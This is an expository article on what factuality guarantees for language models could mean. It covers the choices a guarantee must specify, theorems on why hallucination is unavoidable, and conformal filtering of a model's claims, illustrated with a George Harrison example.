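# What a factuality guarantee could mean for a generative model

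## What a factuality guarantee has to specify

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for biographies, medical explanations and summaries of court cases. Their prose is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. A factuality guarantee is a precise statement, backed by a theorem, a test or a proof, about how much false or unsupported material a model's output can contain. Researchers have proposed several kinds, and two sound guarantees can have almost nothing in common.

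Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to take the words so far and assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). To write, the system picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. Models learn spelling and matching brackets almost perfectly because both follow patterns that recur everywhere, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in its training text, a model can still predict that a date belongs in that position, so it produces one.

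In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Later stages of training remove many such errors, and error rates have fallen a good deal since the early models, but a falling error rate is not yet a guarantee.

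### An answer with one false claim

Suppose someone asks a model about George Harrison's first solo album and gets back four short sentences:

1. George Harrison's first solo album was "Wonderwall Music".
2. It appeared in November 1968.
3. He was 25 at the time.
4. George Martin produced it.

The first three are true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses them in an invented conversation between a user and a system. The fourth is false because Harrison produced the album himself, according to the reference site The Beatles Bible. The mistake is plausible because Martin was the Beatles' producer and his name often appears near theirs in text, and next-word prediction favours such continuations.

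Suppose also that the system displays a passage alongside its answer:

> George Harrison, born on 25 February 1943, was an English musician and a member of the Beatles. "Wonderwall Music", his first solo album, came out in November 1968.

The four sentences together are the response, the whole text that a model returns to one prompt. Each sentence is a claim, a statement that a reader can judge true or false by itself once any missing context is filled in. For example, the reader has to expand "he was 25 at the time" into "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out" before judging it.

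The displayed passage is a source. It entails the first two claims, meaning that if the passage is true, they must be true as well. Some subtraction shows that it also entails the third, since every day in November 1968 falls between Harrison's 25th and 26th birthdays. It does not entail that the fourth is true or that it is false, because it contains nothing about who produced the record.

### Truth, support, confidence and honesty

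Discussions of factuality often run these four together, and the Harrison answer helps to pull them apart.

A claim is true if it matches the world and supported if a source backs it, and it can be one without the other. If the passage had a misprint that put the release in November 1967, a model that copied the date would make a false claim with full support. A model that added that Ringo Starr plays on the album would be right, as Hurwitz (2020) recounts in *Wonderwall Music* on Harrison's official website, but the passage would not support the claim. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* uses common names for the two failures: factuality hallucinations contradict the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the context provided. Rashkin and colleagues measure only support and leave the quality of the source to other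 tests.

Calibrated confidence is a property of many claims taken together. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. If a model gave each of the four Harrison claims a confidence of 0.75, its confidence would match the outcome exactly, since three of the four are true, but it wouldn't help a reader find the false one.

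Honesty is a match between what speakers assert and what they believe. Someone who misremembers the album sleeve and credits George Martin is honest but wrong. Someone who guesses a birthday, states it as fact and happens to be right has still claimed knowledge they did not have. For a model, the nearest equivalent to honesty is probably a match between its stated certainty and whatever internal estimate it has, which is hard to observe. None of the four guarantees compared here ensures honesty, because they all restrict the model's output regardless of what happened inside the model.

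### Five choices

Anyone offering a factuality guarantee has to specify five things to give it a definite meaning: what counts as an error, what the claims are checked against, the unit for counting errors, the population of prompts, and what the system may do instead of answering.

Theorists can postpone the choice of what to call an error. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and prove results that hold however the division is made. For hallucinations, they count any text with at least one falsehood as an error, so the whole Harrison response would be an error because of its claim about George Martin. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, also counts a response as hallucination if every statement is correct but the model reached them by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026),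 in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warn against treating an unsupported claim as a refuted one. Judged against the passage alone, the George Martin claim is only unsupported, and refuting it takes further evidence.

Misleading truths are harder to classify, and most definitions of error do not count them as errors. "Wonderwall Music" never charted in Britain, and a reader who learns only that may well conclude that it flopped everywhere, but it reached number 49 in the United States, according to The Beatles Bible. Kekatos and colleagues accept that a logically sound claim can still mislead, and they treat this as a limit on what formal methods can deliver.

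A factuality guarantee has to specify its reference, which is the body of knowledge that claims are judged against. The reference is usually much larger than any source the system displays. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, allow it to be the Wikipedia pages on a topic, or even every fact that a Google search can reach. Whether a claim counts as an error can depend on the reference chosen. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That is correct about the world but wrong about the passage, so a definition also needs a rule for which of the two prevails.

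Ordinary references also disagree. Hurwitz calls "Wonderwall Music" the first true solo album by a Beatle, while The Beatles Bible counts it as the second, after a film soundtrack by Paul McCartney. Even the second claim in the Harrison answer depends on the country, because the American release came on 2 December.

A guarantee also has to specify who or what judges whether the reference entails a claim. This entailment judge may be an expert, a paid annotator, another language model or a logic solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas). Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their theorem holds for almost any judge. But the guarantee covers only what the judge accepts, so if the judge is careless, it can hold even when the output contains claims that the reference doesn't entail.

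The unit is where guarantees most easily mislead. Suppose a model writes a report of 100 claims, and each claim is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the whole report is free of error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So "99% of claims are correct" and "63% of reports contain a mistake" can describe the same system. For nine in ten reports to be entirely correct, the error rate per claim would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 950.

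Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong, since a model that mixes up two people will get many claims wrong together. Without that assumption, per-claim accuracy is almost no guide to whether a whole response is correct. Suppose a model writes reports of 100 claims each, with 99% of all claims correct. If the errors were concentrated in reports where every claim was wrong, 99% of reports would be perfect, but if each report contained exactly one error, none would be.

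Mohri and Hashimoto report that, before any filtering, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave entirely correct answers about 30% of the time on a test that asks for biographies and 78% of the time on a test of short factual questions. The tests differ in other ways too, but part of the gap is presumably because a biography makes more claims that could be wrong.

Counting by claims requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. "His first solo album, 'Wonderwall Music', appeared in November 1968" could count as one claim or two. A developer who splits true sentences into several claims but counts each false sentence as one will report a lower error rate for the same text. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

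A third possible unit is the long-run average, such as the share of wrong answers over a year of use. This suits an operator who handles a million questions, but a single reader can learn little from it about the answer on the screen.

A guarantee about average accuracy has to specify which prompts the average covers. Suppose 80% of users ask about famous musicians and get an error-free response 95% of the time, while the other 20% ask about obscure musicians and get one 70% of the time. A guarantee that 90% of responses are error-free would be true overall. This is a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over prompts but not necessarily for any particular topic. A conditional guarantee of 90% would have to hold within each group, and it would fail for the users who ask about obscure musicians.

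Statistical guarantees also require new prompts to resemble the ones developers used for testing. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new prompt was equally likely to appear at any position among the test prompts. When users change what they ask, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies, usually without any visible sign.

Finally, a system needs a fallback for when it cannot answer safely. It can abstain, for example by returning "I don't know", or delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest. It can also give a vaguer answer, so that "November 1968" becomes "1968", then "the late 1960s", and eventually nothing. A system without a fallback has to answer every question, including those whose answers it has no means of knowing, and no method of calibration can then guarantee its factuality.

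### Four guarantees in one line each

X denotes the prompt, Y the response, R the reference, S a source that the system displays, and c a single claim.

Conformal filtering removes low-confidence claims, using a threshold from a statistical method known as conformal prediction, so that the reference entails everything left in the filtered response F(X) with at least a chosen probability:

Pr( R ⇒ F(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

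Abstention with a bounded error rate lets the system decline prompts, so that among the prompts it does answer, the share of wrong answers stays below a chosen level:

Pr( Y is wrong | the system answers ) ≤ ε

Attribution requires that for every claim in the response the system displays a source S for which the entailment judge J accepts the sentence "according to S, c":

J(S, c) = yes, for every c in Y

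Certified entailment requires a machine-checked proof that the logical formula for the claim follows from the formulas for the source, where τ stands for translation into logic and ⊢ for "proves":

τ(S) ⊢ τ(c)

The first two formulas contain a probability, so they depend on a population of prompts, and either guarantee can hold even if the George Martin claim sometimes gets through. The last two concern one source and one claim. With the passage above as the only source, both exclude the George Martin claim every time, provided that the judge and the translation are sound. But neither includes the reference R, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the source can still satisfy both guarantees.

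### Why an empty answer passes

A system can trivially satisfy all four conditions by returning nothing. An empty response contains no wrong answers, unsourced claims or unproved claims. Mohri and Hashimoto need this option for their proof, so they stipulate that every reference entails the empty output, which means their filter can always safely fall back to it. Copying works nearly as well, since any passage entails itself, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model that only recites error-free training text also makes no errors.

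Every guarantee therefore needs an accompanying measure of usefulness. For filtering, the natural measure is retention, the share of the original claims that the filter keeps. Removing only the George Martin claim from the Harrison answer and removing every claim both leave an output free of error, but retention is 75% in the first case and zero in the second. Retention is easy to inflate because it gives "Harrison was a musician" the same weight as a release date. For abstention, the equivalent measure is the answer rate, the share of prompts the system answers.

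In 2025, OpenAI published figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's percentages, and the last two are calculated from them. The score gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. The bottom row is a hypothetical model that always answers "I don't know".

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answers | Score per 100 questions |
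|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 54% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 76% | −51 |
| Always "I don't know" | 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the more cautious model but makes far more errors. The cautious model's 26% error rate is a share of all questions. When it does give an answer, it is wrong 54% of the time, so a developer who quotes "the error rate" has to give the denominator. The silent model beats both on the combined score.

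Larger models had the same problem. Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, told them how the scoring worked, and deducted three points for each error in one run and nine in another. All four scored below zero in both runs, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

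## Theorems on when false output is unavoidable

A system can answer some questions without ever making a false statement. Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe one made of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it never makes an error if the database is correct. Yet several papers prove that language models must produce false output, and some of their titles seem to allow no exceptions. Each proof relies on an assumption that this system doesn't meet, usually that the model is calibrated or that it can produce a wide range of text. The theorems limit the guarantees possible for models that meet these assumptions, but they don't rule out factuality guarantees in general.

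### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result concerns facts that follow no pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Reading other posts would not help a model tell whether this is true. The paper calls such arbitrary but plausible pieces of information factoids, and counts every false one as a hallucination.

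The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The model trains on n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each document contains at most one factoid, every factoid in the training data is true, and there are no prompts, which could otherwise induce errors. The proof also assumes that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen factoid look more likely than another.

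The central quantity is the missing mass, the probability that one more document from the same distribution would state a fact absent from all n training documents. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, approximates it by the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. If we set aside a random training document, its fact is new relative to the others exactly when none of them states it. The share of such documents is therefore roughly the chance that the next document states a new fact.

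Calibration here applies to whole pieces of information, since the same fact can be worded in many ways. Factoids to which the model gives the same probability form a group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency with which documents state those factoids. This can be a weak requirement. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a model that gives every statement the same probability passes when all statements form a single group, while finer groups require the model to be closer to the true distribution.

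The proof follows the probability. In the true distribution, unseen facts together have a probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give unseen factoids almost as much, because averaging within groups can shift only a little of it onto the few factoids the model has seen. But almost all unseen factoids are false and the model has no means of picking out the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. With high probability, then,

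hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as falsehoods outnumber facts by a wider margin. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much higher.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share is 20%. (The denominator counts statements, not people. If eight of ten statements gave Einstein's birthday and the other two concerned two unknown people, the share would also be 20%, although two of the three people appear only once.) The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the theorem to prompts and to models that may reply "I don't know", and it supplies explicit constants.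 For a perfectly calibrated model and N training statements, with 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N ≈ 0.18

The bound holds with probability at least 99%. The same theorem guarantees that some calibrated model errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the best calibrated model's error rate lies between 18% and that figure. With only 10,000 statements, the last term would be about 0.9 and the bound would be uninformative.

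The theorem doesn't cover every kind of mistake. Citations of published articles usually appear many times in training data, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent citations, though early chatbots were notorious for it. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or George Harrison's age in the earlier example, which a model can calculate even if no training document states it.

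Despite the paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their bound "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Developers can accept worse calibration in later training in exchange for fewer errors. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam are consistent with this. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, although an exam tests a simpler kind of calibration than the theorem uses. The lookup system is badly calibrated by design, because it assigns zero probability to the many true facts outside its database.

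### From generating to classifying

The 2025 paper also explains errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of possible errors. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

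error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the threshold, taken together.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output. It may accept an error, and then the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Or it may reject valid texts. If the model is calibrated at the threshold, it must then give texts below the threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. Most of this probability goes to errors, because the valid texts below the threshold are few compared with the errors and each gets at most 1/|E|.

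No classifier can do much better than a coin toss on birthdays missing from the training data, so the misclassification rate is close to one half, which pushes the generative model's error rate towards one. Obscure abbreviations are probably similar. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded "PGGB" as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

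Other errors occur because the model fits poorly. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from only the two before it, so after "was completely out of" it cannot use the subject to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model removes this kind of error, but it still cannot determine facts that were never recorded, such as an unrecorded birthday.

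We can expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the loss that pretraining minimizes. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing the shares of training texts and generated texts that exceed the threshold. But this argument concerns the base model, the product of pretraining alone, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They attribute the errors that survive later training to a different cause, tests that give no credit for abstaining.

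### Does giving up calibration help?

A miscalibrated model can avoid errors, but it won't necessarily do so. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the weakest property that makes errors unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They propose innovation, which means giving nonzero probability to statements that are not in the training data.

A model that hallucinates must innovate, since every training statement is true. The converse almost holds too. Suppose that at most k statements are true, that u statements are absent from the training data, and that all of these are equally likely to be true. Each is then true with probability at most k/u. So a model that can produce even one of them will hallucinate, except with probability at most k/u. Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. For any δ between k/u and 1 (a tolerated chance of failure, unrelated to the δ above), with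 probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − k/(δu))

If there are a million facts and a billion unseen statements, then setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence that at least 98% of the model's new output is false. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no information once the training set is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data alone would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps producing new statements.

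The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The framework defines a fact as anything the source distribution can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. And if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, reasoning can't help identify the true ones. A calculator can correctly add two numbers nobody has added before, but the framework excludes this kind of error-free novelty by assumption.

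Das and Srivastava tested the idea on six simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They labelled about 900 outputs themselves and also had four language models judge outputs. Hallucination and innovation rates rose together for every judge. However, the judges assessed whether an output could pass as a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual truth. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

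### A game without probabilities

All of these results assume a distribution of documents. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose the examples. A "language" in its model is any infinite set of strings, so for factuality one can think of it as the set of all true statements.

The game starts with a countable list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string the adversary has not yet revealed. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it is never told which candidate is K or whether its outputs were right. The algorithm generates in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its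 outputs belong to K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can generate in the limit for every countable collection, even though the related task of identifying K is impossible for most interesting collections. E. Mark Gold showed this impossibility in 1967, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections allow identification.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes how the algorithm works. At each step it keeps a chain of candidate languages that contain all the examples so far, each a subset of those before it, and outputs a string from the last one it has reached in the list. After enough steps, K is in the chain. Every later language in the chain is a subset of K, so the output is correct even though the algorithm may never identify which language is K.

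Suppose the candidates are all positive integers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8, in that order, and K is the multiples of 2. The adversary begins with 8, 24, 40 and 56. After one example the algorithm considers only the first candidate, so it may output 3, which is wrong. After four examples all the candidates still fit, so it picks from the multiples of 8 and outputs 16, which is right. When the adversary eventually reveals 2, the algorithm discards the multiples of 4 and 8 and picks from the multiples of 2.

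So in this model, a generator can eventually avoid false output even against an adversary. But a user can't determine from the theorem when that point has been reached. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that for finite collections of languages, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough whichever language the adversary picks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general theorem gives no such number for infinite collections.

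### Validity against breadth

The algorithm avoids errors by limiting its output to a narrow set of strings. In the example, it left out three quarters of the even numbers until the adversary revealed more, and for collections where identification is impossible, its output may keep narrowing forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could avoid errors and still produce the full range of valid strings, a property called breadth.

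A generator mostly cannot have both consistency and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a version of the problem in which the training examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. A generator is consistent if, as the training set grows, the probability that it can output anything other than unseen strings of the target language K goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string of K goes to one. They prove that when identification is impossible for a collection of languages, no generator of a very general type, which includes every generator that writes one token at a time, achieves both for that collection.

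Their proof uses a successful generator to identify K. If the generator could produce exactly the strings of K, the learner could test whether a string belongs to K by checking whether the generator can produce it. This check is computable for a model that writes token by token, since one can follow the string and see whether the model could have chosen each token. The learner would then have examples of strings outside K as well as inside it, which is enough to identify K and contradicts the assumption.

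The impossibility remains even if breadth is relaxed to let the generator miss finitely many strings, provided that it eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the generator is given negative examples, which are strings labelled as outside K. They take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining can matter a great deal. The lookup system avoids the conflict between consistency and breadth by giving up breadth.

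### How often must errors occur?

Consistency is a harsh standard, because a single possible false string violates it however rarely the model would produce it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, return to the adversary's game and allow errors forever, but limit how frequent they can be. Let W(t) be the number of steps up to step t at which the algorithm fails to output a correct unseen string. Its hallucination rate is at most β if, for every language in the collection and every order of examples,

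lim sup W(t)/t ≤ β as t → ∞

In other words, the share of errors so far may exceed β early on, but not by any fixed margin forever.

Even an error rate that tends to zero allows infinitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues build a branching tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth i holds i strings. A language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. Once the adversary reveals one string from a node, the algorithm can safely output the node's other strings, so it can go wrong only when the adversary has revealed them all. After 100 full nodes, the algorithm has made at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%, and after 1,000 nodes the maximum is about 0.2%. The error rate tends to zero, but the errors never stop, because at each branch the adversary can take whichever child the algorithm did not guess.

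Making part of each node unsafe produces a hierarchy. For every β above zero and up to one, there is a collection for which an algorithm can achieve rate β but nothing lower. The collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers is an example for β = 1. The adversary can always name a number larger than any mentioned so far, so the algorithm never gives a right answer. Breadth has a similar hierarchy. No algorithm can guarantee to output more than half of the language, since the adversary may use up the other half as examples. For every breadth from zero to one half and every positive β up to one, some collection permits that breadth and that rate, but nothing better on either measure.

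These rates do not establish a minimum error rate for real chatbots. The hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which are too large for any numbered list, and all the languages that computer programs can recognize fit on such a list. For countable collections, an algorithm can make only finitely many errors while reaching the maximum breadth of one half. A limiting rate also doesn't constrain the first billion answers. Because the definition counts steps, an algorithm could keep its rate low by repeating a few correct strings while most of its distinct outputs were false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also prove the hierarchy for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat an output.

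### Questions that defeat every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument from computability theory that requires no assumptions about training data or calibration. They represent truth as a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

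The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of training, a column for every possible question, and the models' answers in the cells. It then defines the truth so that it contradicts the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal.

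| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth f | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one question. If we instead define the correct answer to the i-th question to differ from the answers of all the first i models, each model is wrong infinitely often. Any single model forms a list of one, so the result applies to every computable model. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends it to models that answer at random and to questions with several right answers.

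The proof's weak point is that it defines the truth only after fixing the list of models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the argument assumes the truth can be defined outside that list. In the version that allows several right answers, every answer counts as correct except the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is an odd definition of truth. In other examples, though, the truth is fixed in advance. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) notes that Banerjee and colleagues base a concrete case of unavoidable hallucination on this halting problem.

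The main reply to the theorem is that infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. If the k-th question that a model answers wrongly comes up with probability one in a million times 1/2ᵏ, all such questions together come up on average once in a million prompts. With enough good training data, the errors can become negligible in this statistical sense, even though the theorem still holds.

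The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever f gives a definite answer, because f allows only one correct output. By this standard, the lookup system hallucinates constantly. If abstaining is acceptable, a system can avoid false answers even on the halting problem. It could run the program for an hour, then answer "yes" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't. The theorem rules out a machine that answers everything correctly, but none of the four guarantees requires one.

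### Excess confidence

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) looks inside the model for the obstacle to eliminating false output. The paper treats inference as an auction in which components, such as a transformer's attention heads, compete to influence the answer. An ideal answer would represent the components' information truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, involve every relevant component and make the best use of the available information.

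A model may have information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome. An answer that makes up a 15% tariff cut is untruthful. If the model responds only that it has no information about the outcome, it leaves out the information it has about the talks. It can also describe the talks and acknowledge that it has no information about the outcome, which is truthful but may not satisfy the user. Most readers would probably not call that last answer a failure of factuality.

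The formal results cover three settings, each with its own rule for measuring what components contribute. In the auction, the four properties conflict when components compete to assert a fact they all hold. When components report probabilities, their average loss differs from the loss of the combined forecast if they disagree about the word that actually comes next. Suppose one component gives that word a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the components have losses of 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average, while the combined forecast has a loss of 0.69. The gap of 0.51 is confidence that the components' separate contributions do not explain. If both components had given 0.5, there would be no gap.

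The calculation does not depend on whether the word makes the sentence true. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that the output must be incorrect, and that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. In the transformer setting, the gap is always positive under the chosen accounting, but dividing the model into channels differently changes the size of the gap without changing the output. "Hallucination" in the title therefore means something different from the false facts that Kalai and Vempala count, so a bound on one does not bound the other.

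Karpowicz also argues that no internal signal can certify truth in the worst case, and cites a related result on detectors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on the game of generation in the limit, shows that a detector that learns only from correct examples cannot reliably recognize hallucinations, but that detection becomes possible once experts supply labelled counterexamples. Karpowicz also proves that a program can check whether an answer stays within what a body of authorized outside evidence entails, under stated conditions on what is computable.

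## Theorems on filtering claims to a set error rate

A developer can also leave the model as it is and edit its output. The lower bounds on hallucination mostly assume calibration or breadth, and a filter that deletes text gives up both. The model may still invent birthdays, but the filter removes doubtful claims so that, for a chosen share of prompts, every remaining claim is true. Setting the filter requires responses in which a judge has marked the false claims, plus one assumption about future prompts. The mathematics comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics.

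### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a program is given a photograph of an animal and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list ("fox squirrel", "marmot" and so on). Even if the probabilities are badly wrong, split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002, turns them into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The procedure below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

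1. Take 500 labelled photographs that the program never saw in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each photograph a score, equal to one minus the probability that the program gave to the right label. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, return every label that would score 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

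The set contains the right label about 90% of the time. To see why, suppose we score the new photograph along with the 500, using a little random noise to break any ties. Under exchangeability, the new photograph could equally well have come in any position among the 501, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The probability that it is among the 451 smallest is therefore 451/501, or 90.02%. When it is, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the right label.

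For n calibration examples and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

This argument holds however good or bad the program is. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the right label 90% of the time, but only because they would contain a large random sample of all the labels. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that bad scores make the sets useless but not invalid, and the same is true of text.

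### A response as a set of statements

Free text has no short list of labels. A set of all acceptable biographies of George Harrison would be too large to compute, and nobody would want to read it. Mohri and Hashimoto get round this by letting one response stand for a set. For any response y, they define E(y) as the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = { y′ : y′ ⇒ y }

The full answer to the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The response "in Kentucky" represents the set of statements that imply it, including "in Hodgenville, Kentucky", "in Louisville, Kentucky" and the full answer. The response "in Louisville, Kentucky" represents a smaller set that doesn't include the full answer.

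A response y is correct when the reference entails it, which is also the condition for the reference to belong to E(y). A method that guarantees coverage therefore also guarantees correctness. Deleting a claim from a response enlarges its set, much as adding a label enlarges the prediction set for a photograph, and the empty response has the largest set. The method can be applied without listing the members of any of these sets.

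### The algorithm and its bound

Mohri and Hashimoto turn this idea into a filter in six steps.

1. **Split.** GPT-4 divides each response into small claims.
2. **Score.** Each claim gets a confidence score. One option is to ask GPT-4 for a number between 0 and 1. Another is to generate five more responses to the same prompt and count how many support the claim.
3. **Label.** The entailment judge marks every claim in the calibration responses as entailed by the reference or not. Mohri and Hashimoto did this themselves for 50 prompts per test, having found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers.
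4. **Find each lowest safe threshold.** For each calibration response, this is the lowest cut-off from which every stricter cut-off also leaves only true claims. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
5. **Take the quantile.** Sort the n safe thresholds and pick the k-th smallest, with k as above.
6. **Filter and merge.** For a new prompt, delete every claim that scores below this threshold, and let GPT-4 merge the rest into prose.

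The proof carries over with the lowest safe threshold in place of the photograph's score. The new response has a lowest safe threshold too, though nobody knows it, because nobody has labelled the response. (One always exists, since a high enough cut-off deletes everything.) By exchangeability, it ranks among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). Whenever it does, the chosen threshold is safe for the new response and only true claims survive. Hence

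1 − α ≤ Pr( R ⇒ F(X) ) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound is the guarantee, and the upper bound limits how far the filter can overshoot its target. The upper bound needs more assumptions. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that one of them is that every unfiltered response contains an error. If 97% of responses were correct before filtering, a filter with a 90% target could delete nothing and its output would still be correct 97% of the time.

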